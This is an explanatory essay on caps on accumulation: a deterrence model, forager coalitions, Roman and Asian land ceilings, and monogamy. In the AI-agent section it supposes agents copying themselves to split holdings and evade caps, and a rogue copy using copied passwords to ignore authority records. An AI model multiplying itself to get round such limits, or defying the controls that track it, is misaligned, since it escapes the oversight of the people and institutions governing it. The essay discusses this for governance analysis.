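# Human limits on accumulation and whether they could govern AI agents

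## What a cap on accumulation is and what it takes to enforce one

Human societies have often limited how much one person, family or firm may gather. Foragers have joined forces against bullies, republics have set ceilings on landholding, churches and states have allowed each man one wife, town councils have ruled on who could wear silk, and competition authorities still block some mergers. These limits had different purposes, and many of them worked only partly. The question is whether similar limits could bind AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as buying, writing code or sending messages. Unlike a landowner, an agent can be copied a thousand times within hours, so if each copy counts as a separate holder, a limit per holder may allow what is really one agent to gather a thousand times as much.

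### Four kinds of cap, five questions

A cap is a rule or norm that limits how much of something one holder may have, use, pass on or combine. The holder is the person, family, firm or agent whose total counts against the cap. Caps come in four kinds:

- on what someone holds, such as a maximum number of hectares per family;
- on what someone displays or consumes, such as a ban on silk below a certain rank;
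- on what someone passes on, such as a ceiling on what any one heir may receive;
- on combining with others, such as a law that stops two large competitors from merging.

The kinds of cap overlap, since a ceiling on bequests works, over a few generations, as a ceiling on holdings. But enforcing them requires quite different information. Anyone in the street can see who is wearing silk, while a limit on hectares needs a survey or a register, and a limit on bequests needs checking only when somebody dies.

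This section compares these different rules by asking the same five questions about each. The questions are a working frame, not any one author's theory. "Enforcer" means whoever detects and punishes a breach, whether neighbours, a court, a state, or a platform that runs accounts.

1. What does the rule measure? Hectares are easier to count than influence.
2. Who counts as one holder? A father and his grown son may be one household or two owners, and the total depends on the answer.
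3. Who detects a breach?
4. Who punishes it? Neighbours may see everything and be too weak to act on it.
5. What does the enforcer gain? Enforcement costs effort and sometimes makes enemies, so someone must get something for it, if only safety from the person under the cap.

### When breaking a cap pays

The third and fourth questions have a standard treatment in economics. The economist Gary Becker, Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. A stripped-down version is enough here. Let a holder gain *G* by exceeding the cap, let *p* be the chance that the enforcer catches the breach, and let *F* be the penalty. The holder ends up with *G* − *F* if caught and with *G* otherwise, which averages out at *G* − *pF*. Staying under the cap brings nothing extra. So exceeding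 it pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*.

If a breach is worth 20 units and the enforcer catches one in five, the penalty has to be more than 100 units to deter. (Becker worked with utility rather than units of wealth, which allows for people who dislike or enjoy risk.)

An enforcer can raise either *p* or *F*. Raising *F* seems cheaper, because a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one, but an enforcer can't take more than the holder has or more than it can reach. Becker reported that people with experience of the courts commonly held that changing the chance of conviction has more effect than changing the punishment, though he found no prominent theory that explained why.

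Raising *p* costs money. For seven major felonies in the United States in 1965, police and courts spent on average about $500 per reported offence and about $2,000 per arrest. In the simplest form of Becker's model, the work police and courts do equals *p* times the number of offences, so if breaches become ten times as common, the enforcer must do ten times the work to keep the same chance of catching each one. This is a modest problem when the breaches come from landowners, but it could be a serious one when they come from software.

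The condition describes people only crudely. Many people obey rules they could profitably break, out of habit or because they think the rule is fair. *F* can include shame and lost friendships, and for small communities it has to, but then it becomes hard to measure.

### When splitting pays

A holder can also evade a cap without formally breaking it by splitting, which means dividing a holding among several nominal holders under one control. According to Roman tradition, Licinius Stolo, the politician behind a famous land limit, evaded his own law by making his son a separate holder. A holder gains from splitting when one more allowance is worth more than what it takes to add one more nominal holder.

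Suppose a cap limits each holder to 100 units of land, and a landowner who wants 10,000 values each unit at 1. To get around the cap, the landowner needs other adults to hold land in their own names and hand over the proceeds. A son will do this for the equivalent of 40 units and a cousin for 80. Both are worth paying, because each brings an allowance of 100. A stranger isn't, because a stranger might keep the land, and the landowner puts the cost of using one at 130. The landowner ends up controlling 300 units, having paid 120 for the extra 200. That is three times the cap but only 3% of what the landowner wanted, because trustworthy relatives run out.

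Now suppose each new nominal holder costs 0.01 units. The same person can add ninety-nine of them for less than one unit and control the full 10,000. An inspector checking all hundred accounts would find every one within the limit. A stricter cap hardly helps, because at 10 units per holder the evader needs 999 extra holders, which cost about 10 units. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many parties in a system that grants something to each identity.

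The effect of detection depends on whether exposing one sham holder leads the enforcer to the others. Suppose the enforcer has a 5% chance of exposing each sham holder and confiscates what it finds. If each exposure leads no further, the evader loses about five of the ninety-nine sham holders and keeps 9,505 units on average. If one exposure lets the enforcer trace the rest and take everything, a hundred-way split survives less than 1% of the time and leaves an average of 62 units, which is worse than obeying. The evader would then do best to split among about twenty holders, which leaves about 755 units on average.

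Tracing removes most of the profit from cheap splitting, but if confiscation is the only penalty, the result is still far from the lawful 100. To make even one sham holder unprofitable, the enforcer would have to expose it more than half the time or add a penalty beyond confiscation. The numbers are invented, but with other numbers, too, the result would depend on whether the enforcer can tell which holders belong together once new ones are nearly free.

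### What an AI agent is, and what a copy contains

An AI agent consists of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and software that lets it do more than answer. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) sorts these additions into planning, memory and tools. An agent asked to arrange a holiday abroad breaks the task into smaller steps, stores what it learns about prices and preferences, and uses outside services to search and book. It may use the passwords or payment details of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. AutoGPT, an early agent from 2023, could already start subagents to help with a task, though not reliably.

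"Copying an agent" can mean several things, since the parts behave differently.

| Part | What it is | What happens when someone copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model responds | The copy is exact |
| Instructions and code | The prompts, tools and rules around the model | The copy is exact |
| Memory | Stored records of past work, contacts and unfinished tasks | The copy is exact at first, then the two diverge |
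| Permissions and accounts | Passwords, keys, and the standing they give with a bank or website | The password copies like any text; the account behind it remains a single account |
| Compute | The processing power on which the agent runs | Nothing copies; each running copy needs its own share |

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that someone copying an AI can copy the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. They ask which of two copies counts as the original, but leave the question open. Most users never possess the weights of the leading models. They instead start another session on the developer's machines, which for most purposes has the same effect as copying the model, but the developer can see the new session and refuse it.

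The row on permissions matters most for caps. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) built a system for moving a long-lived agent from one model or server to another. Two versions of the agent could end up running at once, and a name or serial number can't tell them apart because both carry it. The system therefore records which version currently has authority to act, and the old version loses that authority before the new one resumes. This works among copies that respect the record. A rogue copy with working passwords can ignore it, and Zhao and Zhao say their design can't control such a copy. Stopping it requires an outside party, such as the service that issued the passwords and can cancel them.

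Whether a new copy counts as a new holder therefore depends on what the cap counts. If it counts running instances, copying an agent is enough to split its holdings. If it counts accounts, splitting requires opening another account. If it counts verified human principals, copying does not help unless the copier can also borrow or forge a person's identity. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new instance is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. The figure expresses scale and is not a measurement, but starting an instance is clearly easier. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which proposes tying an agent's cryptographic key to its weights, argues that others cannot trust an agent with funds, or hold it accountable, if they cannot distinguish it from a copy. One way around the problem is to count the whole lineage, meaning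 an agent and all its copies and modified successors, as one holder.

### What stays scarce, and what agents can do in late 2026

Compute, time and access remain scarce even when AI agents can be copied. An AI cannot run without compute, as Arbel and colleagues stress, and a thousand copies doing similar work need roughly a thousand times the compute of one. Copies can work in parallel, but they cannot speed up a delivery, a court date or an experiment that takes a month. Access depends on other people, who decide whether to open an account, grant a licence or sign a contract. An enforcer might measure any of these instead of the number of agents.

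*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives an example of what compute costs in practice. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for each human one, measured by running time rather than results.

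OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains this as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model succeeds about half the time. Early in 2026, the best estimate for a leading model on software tasks was around 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended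 tasks. Progress is still exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models lag on work that requires judgment, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Much of what a cap might restrict, such as trading, opening accounts or writing software, is closer to the kind of work a computer can check.

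Scholars disagree about whether penalties would deter such agents. Kolt doubts that the usual tools will work, because agents may act too fast and too strangely for people to monitor, and it is unclear how one would fine them. In the deterrence condition, both *p* and *F* might then be close to zero. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent competent enough to pursue a goal will avoid whatever obstructs it, so taking away the agent's money or compute should deter it whether or not it feels anything. In their simulation, language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change.

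That is some evidence for their view, but responding to payoffs in a simulation is easier than responding to a penalty that may fall on a different copy. If several copies share a goal, punishing one does the others little harm. An enforcer can avoid the problem by punishing the human principal, if it can find one. Arbel and colleagues accept that this is often the right tool, but note that the principal may be abroad, penniless or dead, and may have had no way of knowing what the agent would do.

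## Coalitions against dominant individuals in small-scale societies

Hunter-gatherers in small mobile bands have no courts, police or land registers, so any limit on what one person may accumulate has to come from the other people in camp. *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, gives the best-known account of how they impose such limits. It builds on an article he published in 1993.

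Boehm calls the arrangement a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the many are on top. A strong male chimpanzee bullies the rest of his group, but in a band of foragers the others combine to hold down anyone who tries to do the same. They act because each of them fears being dominated, and doing it together gives them the courage.

The theory answers a puzzle that another anthropologist, Bruce Knauft, had posed. The African great apes are hierarchical. Human foragers seem to have lived as rough equals for a very long time, and then, from about five thousand years ago, people increasingly lived under chiefs and kings. The puzzle is how a species could lose its desire for hierarchy and then recover it so quickly. Boehm argues that humans never lost it. Foragers want to dominate as much as anyone does, so they have to keep stopping each other from doing it.

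These coalitions mainly limit a person's power over other adults. Wealth matters too, because a man who controls the meat may go on to control people, and because foragers despise stinginess almost as much as arrogance. Richard Lee, who lived with the !Kung of the Kalahari desert in southern Africa, found that their leaders never owned more than the average household in camp and often owned much less.

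### From ridicule to killing

Lee also recorded the mildest way of enforcing the cap, which anthropologists call "insulting the meat". A !Kung hunter who has killed a large animal comes home and sits in silence. When someone asks, he says he saw nothing much. The people who go to carry the kill back then complain loudly that he has dragged them all this way for a pile of bones. A healer told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to see himself as a chief and everyone else as his servants, so they belittle his meat to "cool his heart".

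A rule about ownership has a similar effect. The meat belongs to whoever owns the first arrow that hit the animal, even if that person stayed in camp, and the owner has to share it out among all the households. Since the men often trade arrows, the honour of handing out meat falls more or less at random instead of going to the best hunters.

People who ignore these hints face more direct ridicule. When a Hadza man in Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they let him know they found it funny. Disobedience is the next step. The Arapaho of North America let a chief they no longer respected keep his title but ignored his orders.

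Ostracism is harsher, and the anthropologist Jean Briggs experienced it while living as an adopted daughter with a small Inuit band in northern Canada. Visiting sportsmen had ruined one of the band's two canoes and wanted to borrow the other. Briggs objected angrily on the band's behalf, though nobody had asked her to. For about three months people were polite to her but mostly left her alone in her tent. They relented after a third party explained that she had been angry for their sake. Boehm reads the episode as a reaction to someone who had tried to decide for the group. The episode also shows that a band can punish the wrong person, or at least punish for the wrong reason.

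A band can also move away from a domineering person or send that person away. The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent, and Geronimo's Apache followers left him when his campaigns became nearly suicidal. The Aranda of Australia sent an older man away for several weeks for trying to take over other people's ritual rights. Permanent expulsion is more serious, since someone who has no band left to join may not survive.

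Killing is the last resort. A !Kung man called /Twi had killed three people when the community ambushed him in daylight. As he lay dying, all the men shot poisoned arrows into him, and after his death the women joined them in stabbing the body with spears. This spread the responsibility so widely that his relatives had no single killer to take revenge on. Inuit bands instead guarded against revenge by choosing a close relative of the offender to do the killing.

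These precautions matter because such a system is most likely to fail when the group has to punish someone. Even if everyone agrees that a man is dangerous, the first person to say so risks being killed. Early Scandinavian explorers in Greenland described a physically powerful shaman who killed repeatedly while the rest of his band treated him with great respect. He was still unpunished when their reports ended. Boehm knew of no nomadic band in which such a man had ruled for life or passed his power to a successor, though he said he would welcome an example.

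Boehm examined scores of studies of foragers to find a few dozen usable reports, which he acknowledges are not a statistical sample. He found executions of domineering people on three continents and desertions on two. Anthropologists probably heard about many of the killings rather than witnessing them. The reports establish that bands in very different places have killed or deserted domineering people. They don't show how often bands failed to act, because a visitor can easily miss inaction.

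### Why a band could enforce the rule

Chimpanzees don't use clubs or aimed missiles when they fight within the group, so size, strength and teeth decide most contests. Among humans, a spear or a poisoned arrow lets a weak man kill a strong one from a distance, and the strong man's size may make him easier to hit. James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza, pointed out that any man with a hunting weapon can ambush and kill someone he fears, or kill them in their sleep. Several armed men together can kill a bully with little risk to themselves. Boehm suggests that weapons could have transformed politics by 500,000 years ago, and perhaps much earlier, but wooden spears rarely survive and there is no direct evidence of the politics of that period.

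The primatologist Bernard Chapais has applied the same reasoning to mating. *Evolution of Multilevel Social Systems in Nonhuman Primates and Humans* (Grueter, Chapais and Zinner, 2012) describes his "levelling hypothesis". In this account, early human ancestors moved from promiscuous groups to groups in which some males each monopolised several females. Lethal weapons then made males more equal as fighters, so it became too dangerous to shut many of them out of mating. Most males ended up with one mate and a few with several. Under a rival hypothesis, monogamy spread because mothers did better when a male provided for only one family. Chapais objects that the rival hypothesis predicts very little polygyny, whereas most human societies allow it. This favours his account somewhat, but present-day marriage customs are weak evidence about deep prehistory.

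Weapons are more effective because people in a band can't easily hide what they have. A band typically has thirty to fifty members, of whom perhaps half a dozen are adult hunters, and a large carcass is hard to conceal. People also gossip constantly, so the group keeps track of who has been mean or bossy. The chance of detection in the deterrence condition is therefore close to one. A hunter also can't disguise how much meat he has by splitting it among invented relatives, because everybody in camp knows everybody else.

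There is also little to accumulate. Meat spoils, and a household that moves several times a year has to carry what it owns. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* (Ronay, 2025) notes that this mobility limits hoarding. Sharing works as insurance, since even a good hunter often comes home with nothing. Among the Ache of Paraguay, someone outside the immediate family had acquired three quarters of what the average person ate, and the Ache shared most widely the foods that came in large, unpredictable amounts. People who enforce the sharing rule therefore get a meal on days when their own hunt fails.

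Finally, people can leave. A forager usually has relatives or trading partners in other bands, and a leader who doesn't control the local water or game can't make followers stay. But being able to leave also helps offenders. A man who kills a rival in a jealous rage usually moves to another band, which accepts him.

### Why a bystander would help the victim

Even with good weapons, standing up to a bully is risky, and everyone would prefer that someone else do it. *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), by the biologist Sergey Gavrilets, models how a willingness to help could evolve anyway.

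The model starts with a group of individuals who differ in strength. Whenever one of them finds a unit of some resource, another may try to take it, and both then decide whether to fight or give way. When fights are damaging and no one else helps, the weak learn to give way, and the strong end up with most of the resources and most of the offspring.

The important assumption concerns how resources turn into offspring. If individual *i* holds *R*ᵢ, its share of the group's reproduction is

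*w*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ^β / Σⱼ *R*ⱼ^β,

where the sum runs over everyone in the group and β measures how strongly success depends on having more than the others. Take β = 2 and a group of three, in which a bystander holds 4 units, a strong individual 5 and a weak one 3. The bystander's share is 16 / (16 + 25 + 9), or 32%. Now the strong one takes 2 units from the weak one. The bystander still has 4 units, but its share falls to 16 / (16 + 49 + 1), or about 24%. So the bystander loses from a theft in which it had no part.

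Gavrilets calls this the "egalitarian drive", and it depends on β being greater than 1. At β = 1 the theft makes no difference to the bystander, and below 1 the bystander gains from it.

The helper still loses something by stopping the theft, and never gets any of the resource in return. To test whether the drive is strong enough to outweigh this loss, Gavrilets simulated 200 groups, usually of ten individuals, with separate genes for how readily each individual would fight as an owner, a bully or a helper. Two allies' combined strength was their average strength times 2^α. If α is 1, their strengths add up, and if α is 3, the pair is eight times as strong as its average member. Helping evolved when α was about 3 or more. It evolved more easily in small groups, in groups with steep hierarchies, and where individuals could judge each other's strength reliably. Bullying then fell sharply but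 never disappeared.

The model does not need the helper to be related to the victim, to expect a favour back or to gain a reputation. It does need a high value of α, at which two allies are worth eight fighters. That is a strong assumption, although weapons and ambushes might partly justify it, and Gavrilets expects that allowing more than one helper would strengthen the effect. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, reach a similar result with entirely selfish individuals, who want to dominate and resent being dominated. As their capacity for language grows, gossip lets the resentful find each other, and at some point the whole group suddenly becomes the dominant coalition. Both models show that such a coalition could have arisen among self-interested individuals, but not that it did.

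### What changes when food can be stored

Mobility and the lack of stores may help to keep a band level, but settled foragers who stored food varied in how equal they were. The Kwakiutl of North America's Northwest Coast lived in permanent villages, stored food, and had social classes and leaders with real authority. The Tolowa and the Coastal Yurok also lived in permanent villages and stored food, but they kept their leaders weak. Herders vary in the same way. Boehm thinks most early farmers stayed politically egalitarian long after they had domesticated plants and animals. Storage seems to give a would-be chief resources he could use to gain power, but it doesn't determine whether the others will let him.

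Marriage patterns are consistent with this. Foragers are mostly monogamous, while herders and farmers practise considerable polygyny. Grueter and colleagues suggest that agriculture and land tenure brought polygyny back by creating economic inequality. A man with land or cattle can support several wives even if he is no more skilled with weapons than his neighbours.

The Yanomamö of the Amazon, who grow crops and hunt, are egalitarian by some measures but not by others. Boehm considers them egalitarian because no man can give another an order. One headman who wanted the village tidied before a feast had to start raking it himself and wait for others to join in. Ronay contrasts them with egalitarian foragers because their game is concentrated along rivers, where a forceful man can seize and hold a good spot. Yanomamö men also beat their wives and capture women in raids, and the coalition of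 equals does little to stop them.

### Do foragers want equality?

That last point is part of a wider criticism. *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) shows that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven respects: physical condition and skill, social ties, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, property and land, and reproduction. It also finds that people in these societies do not consistently prefer equal outcomes. The paper proposes calling a society egalitarian if its circumstances let most people secure their own food, status and autonomy.

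On this view, much of the levelling comes from people looking after themselves. In demand sharing, for example, people ask for part of what someone else has and expect to get it, and a successful hunter shares because refusing is unpleasant. People also pool risks, cultivate a good name, decide by consensus and move away from those they dislike. They put down the arrogant too, but this is one process among several.

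Boehm's view is closer to this than it may seem. He wrote that foragers aim for a mutual respect that leaves each person's autonomy intact, not for "true and absolute equality". He also accepted that the rule mostly protects male heads of household from one another, while authority within the family is much less restricted. An Ona man from Tierra del Fuego told a visiting scientist who had asked about chiefs that "the men are all captains and all the women are sailors". In *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, Meliou and Ramoglou object to the new definition on related grounds, arguing that a person's social position affects whether and how far they can use such processes.

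The main disagreement is over what keeps bands egalitarian. Boehm holds that their members deliberately enforce a shared rule. If sharing on demand and the freedom to leave would produce most of the equality anyway, coalitions are needed only against the rare man who can't be shamed or avoided. The ethnographic cases don't settle this, since most of those bands had coalitions, sharing on demand and the freedom to leave all at once.

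Groups also tolerate dominant people more in some circumstances than in others. Ronay argues that groups put up with them, and sometimes want them, when facing a rival group. A coalition may need its strongest member in a war even if it restrains that member in peacetime.

Boehm's claim is best supported as a claim about power. Members of mobile bands on several continents have joined forces against bullies, sometimes killing them, and lasting personal rule among such bands is rare or unknown. There is much weaker evidence that all foragers do this, that they do it for the sake of equality, or that it goes back hundreds of thousands of years.

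## Limits on landholding, from Rome to the twentieth century

People in a small camp can see what each hunter has, and most of it spoils within days. Farmland lasts for generations, and a rich family can hold more of it than its neighbours will ever see, so limiting landholding takes a written rule and someone with the authority to apply it. The best-known early attempt comes from the Roman Republic.

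Roman tradition dates a limit on landholding to 367 BC. Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation) says that two tribunes, Gaius Licinius Stolo and Lucius Sextius, proposed that nobody should hold more than 500 iugera of land, about 125 hectares. Tribunes were officials whom the common people elected and who could veto public business. The two also proposed to ease debts and to open one of the two consulships, the highest offices in the state, to commoners. The patricians, Rome's hereditary nobility, persuaded other tribunes to veto the bills, but the bills eventually passed.

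### Which land the limit covered

When Rome defeated its neighbours in Italy, it took part of their land. The state gave some of this to settlers and sold or leased some. According to Appian's *Civil Wars*, a history from the second century AD, it let anyone willing work the rest in return for a tenth of the grain and a fifth of the fruit. But the rich took most of it and came to treat it as their own. Appian describes the 500-iugera rule as a limit on how much of this public land a person could hold. He adds that nobody could graze more than 100 cattle or 500 sheep on it, and that holders had to swear to obey.

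Many modern historians think a limit of 500 iugera is far too high for 367 BC. Roselaar (2009) reviews the arguments in *Public land in the Roman Republic*. Rome controlled about 1,900 square kilometres at the time, and the public part might just have been enough to give each of 300 senators 500 iugera. That land could not also have fed their animals, since a full allowance of cattle and sheep needed about 1,800 iugera more. Most of these historians therefore date the limit to the early second century BC, before 167, when the elder Cato mentioned it in a speech.

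Roselaar defends the traditional date. Livy usually reports land laws, but he mentions no such law in the early second century. He does report that officials prosecuted many people in 298 BC for holding more land than the law allowed, so some limit already existed. She thinks the grazing rule came somewhat later, once Rome had conquered the mountain pastures.

Roselaar explains the generous figure by arguing that the limit covered public and private land together. Hardly anyone in 367 owned 500 iugera outright, but some men may have passed that total by adding public land, which the state could take back without touching anyone's property. The historian Dominic Rathbone argues that the rule covered private land only. Roselaar finds this very unlikely, because the state had no right to make people give up private property and the political quarrel had always been about public land. She accepts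 that nobody can prove her reading directly, but it explains why Romans in the second century largely ignored the limit, which other readings do not. By then many of them owned more than 500 iugera privately, so a cap on the total was out of date.

### Licinius Stolo and his son

The most famous person to break the rule was Licinius Stolo, who had proposed it. According to Livy, Marcus Popilius Laenas prosecuted him ten years after it passed because he and his son together occupied 1,000 iugera. Stolo had emancipated his son to get round the law, and he was fined 10,000 asses (bronze coins).

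Stolo's scheme looked legal because he had emancipated his son. A Roman son normally stayed under his father's legal power for as long as the father lived, and whatever he acquired belonged to the father. Land in the son's name would therefore have counted towards Stolo's own 500 iugera. Emancipation made the son a separate landholder with his own allowance, and each of them held exactly the 500 iugera allowed.

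Stolo could split his holding only as many times as he had sons, and an emancipated son was free to keep the land for himself. The scheme also failed once somebody added the two holdings together, which was easy with a well-known politician and his son.

The penalty was weak, however. The fine was 20 asses for each iugerum over the limit, and Roselaar points out that the law did not order the state to take the extra land. A holder who paid and kept the land could in theory be fined again, but the risk was small. The magistrates who could prosecute belonged to the same class as the offenders, and Roselaar cites the historian Daniel Gargola's view that they prosecuted mainly when a trial would help their careers.

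Livy wrote more than three centuries after these events, and Roselaar treats the story as legend, but it still reflected badly on the law. In a passage that Elpenor reproduces online, the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen noted that the men who wrote the law came from the class that profited from public land, and he wondered whether they had meant to solve the problem.

Later landholders went further than Stolo. Plutarch, in *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus* (1921 translation), writes that the law restrained the rich for a short time. Then they took over their poorer neighbours' leases under invented names, and finally they held most of the land openly in their own. Appian reports that a few holders made sham transfers to relatives while most ignored the rule. By this stage nobody enforced the cap, and without the risk of enforcement, splitting a holding isn't worth the trouble.

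The state also lost track of what it owned. In 210 BC it confiscated the land of Capua, a city south of Rome that had sided with Hannibal. Five years later, Roselaar writes, it was already offering informers a tenth of the value of any of this land that they could show had been appropriated. In 173 the Senate had to send a consul to find the boundaries between public and private land again, because people had gradually moved their own boundaries outwards onto public land.

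### A commission to enforce the limit

In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus revived the cap, this time clearly for public land only. He believed that the rich and their slaves had driven free farmers off the land, and that Rome was running out of men who could serve as soldiers. His law again allowed each holder 500 iugera but added 250 for each son. This made part of what Stolo had done lawful, because a man with two sons could now keep 1,000 iugera without any pretence.

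Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, put the maximum for a family at 1,000 iugera, however many sons it had, and many historians have followed him. Roselaar thinks there was no such maximum. The figure of 1,000 comes from two late and unreliable texts, and Tiberius Gracchus, who wanted Romans to have more children, had little reason to stop the allowance at two children. She also thinks daughters counted.

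The larger change was that the state would now take the excess land and give it to the poor. Landholders would have secure possession of what they were allowed to keep. The new settlers could not sell their plots, so the rich could not buy them up. Mommsen put each plot at 30 iugera, but Roselaar thinks it was more likely about 10 iugera, since earlier settlers in Roman colonies never received more than that.

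A commission of three men would carry this out. Appian writes that the law alarmed the rich mainly because the commissioners meant they could no longer ignore it. The first three were Tiberius, his younger brother Gaius and his father-in-law Appius Claudius. The people feared that the law would fail unless Tiberius's family took charge of it. Every family that received land would be grateful to the Gracchi, which gave the commissioners a strong motive to enforce the law but also frightened other politicians.

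The landholders also had real grievances. They had planted vines, put up buildings and buried their parents on the land. They had given it to daughters as dowries and borrowed against it. Some had bought it from a neighbour in good faith. Tiberius at first offered compensation, then withdrew the offer.

Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. He was one of the two large holders of public land whose names survive. Tiberius asked the assembly to remove Octavius from office, although nobody had the power to remove a tribune during his term. A majority of the 35 voting tribes agreed, and the law passed. Tiberius then proposed to spend the treasure that the king of Pergamum had just left to Rome, by one account on equipment for the new farms. Money and foreign affairs were the Senate's business, and senators accused him of wanting to be king. When he stood for a second term, a crowd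 of senators led by Scipio Nasica, the other known large holder, attacked his supporters with clubs and broken benches. They killed Tiberius near the temple on the Capitol and threw the bodies of the dead into the Tiber that night.

Roselaar concludes that the dispute over money and power provoked the killing more than the land law did. acoup.blog's *Collections* (2025) is also sympathetic to the senators, arguing that they had some reason to see a threat to the political order. The Senate then let the commission continue, which fits this reading.

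The commission then had to find out who held what. Appian says that when holders failed to declare their land, the commissioners invited informers, and many lawsuits followed. Many owners had lost their contracts or had ambiguous ones. Others had ploughed beyond their own fields for so long that the old boundary had disappeared. New surveys moved some people from good land to swamp.

In 129 BC Rome's Italian allies, who still farmed much of the public land, complained, and the general Scipio Aemilianus took up their case. He persuaded the Senate that someone less partisan than the land commissioners should decide which land was public. The task went to the consul Tuditanus, who began it, saw how difficult it was and, according to Appian, used a war in Illyria as an excuse to leave. Nobody brought cases to the commissioners any more, so they had nothing to do. The cap and the commission remained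 in law, but the commission could not obtain more land without the power to judge disputes.

The commission had achieved a good deal in about four years. Roselaar measured the surveyed field grids that most probably date from its work and found 387 square kilometres, enough for about 15,500 plots of 10 iugera. Because some of that land stayed with its previous holders and other grids may also belong to this period, she estimates that there were between 15,000 and 50,000 settlers, probably near the lower figure.

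It is less clear whether the law addressed the right problem. According to acoup.blog, Tiberius was trying to solve a problem that did not exist, though he could not have known this. The census had shown the number of citizens falling for thirty years, but Roselaar thinks the count fell because fewer people registered, while the population grew. She thinks poor farmers in central Italy did lack land. But most large estates stood on private land, which the law did not cover.

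Gaius Gracchus restarted the distributions as tribune in 123 BC and died in political violence two years later. Later laws allowed holders to sell, stopped the distributions and, by 111 BC, turned public land within the old limit into private property. Appian says that the rich bought out or evicted the poor as soon as sales became legal, but Roselaar thinks that the first of these laws freed only the older holders to sell. On either account, large landholders ended up with full ownership of up to 500 iugera each of former public land.

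### Land ceilings in Asia after 1945

After the Second World War, several Asian governments set a ceiling on landholdings, took or bought the land above it, and passed that land on to tenants and labourers, with very different results.

| Country | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, from 1946 | About 1 hectare of rented-out land for a landlord living in the village, none for an absentee; more in Hokkaido | About a third of farmland changed hands; the share worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth |
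| Taiwan, 1953 | About 3 hectares of medium-quality rice land | About a sixth of farmland passed from landlords to tenants, on top of earlier sales of public land |
| South Korea, 1950 | About 3 hectares | The share worked by tenants fell from about two-thirds in 1945 to under a tenth |
| India, state laws revised after 1972 | From 4 to 7 hectares of the best irrigated land up to about 22 hectares of dry land, for a family of five | Under 2% of farmland reached new owners |

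In South Korea, much of the landholding ceiling's effect came before anyone enforced it. Landlords expected to lose their land on poor terms, so many sold it to their tenants first.

Indian landowners had more time to prepare for limits and better ways to avoid them. The states passed their first ceilings in the 1950s and 1960s, often after years of public debate, and owners used the delay to divide their estates on paper. Many relied on benami holding, in which one person pays for or controls property held in another's name. The named holder might be a relative, a servant or an invented person, much like the fictitious leaseholders in Plutarch. Some early laws applied the ceiling to each individual, so a large family could keep more land by dividing it among its members. The national guidelines of 1972 treated the family as one holder but allowed each adult son a separate ceiling.

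The Japanese law was much harder to evade in this way. It added together the land of relatives who lived in one household. It also generally went by who had owned the land in November 1945, before the reform became law, so a landlord gained nothing by putting fields in his brother's name after that date.

Three common explanations for the difference all fit. Japan had good land registers, and its colonial governments had surveyed Taiwan and Korea field by field, whereas many Indian tenants had no written record of their tenancy and village record-keepers often depended on the local landowners. Landlords in East Asia had lost much of their hold on government. The Nationalists who ruled Taiwan had come from the mainland and owned little land on the island, while Indian state legislatures were full of landowners and their allies. Finally, East Asia faced outside pressure to reform. American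 occupation authorities pushed the reform through in Japan, and the United States encouraged it in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments also feared that communists would win over the peasants.

Because the East Asian cases had all three advantages, comparing them with India cannot show which one mattered most. Differences within India help a little. West Bengal had no foreign army and no exceptional land registers, but from 1967 it had left-wing governments, on and off at first, that wanted to find the land. They encouraged peasants to point out benami fields, because the people who worked these fields could often identify them even when the register was no help. The state has a small part of India's farmland but accounts for about a fifth of the land redistributed under ceilings nationwide.

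Something similar happened in Japan, where each village elected a land committee with five seats for tenants, three for landlords and two for farmers who owned their fields. The tenants knew who owned which land, and they stood to receive any excess land the committee found. Counting a household as one holder closed the gap that Stolo had used, but enforcing that definition against a landlord took people with the tenants' knowledge and motive. In Rome, the settlers had the motive too, but the power to decide disputed cases passed to a consul who gained nothing by using it.

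## Monogamy as a limit on the number of spouses

Rich Romans held far more land than the law allowed, but even emperors had only one wife at a time. This limit outlasted the Roman Empire and is now the law in most countries.

Most societies have not required monogamy. Anthropologists often use a sample of 186 societies to represent the range of human cultures. Of these, 153 allowed a man to have several wives at once (polygyny), 31 allowed only one spouse, and 2 allowed a woman to have several husbands (Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato, 2025, *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*).

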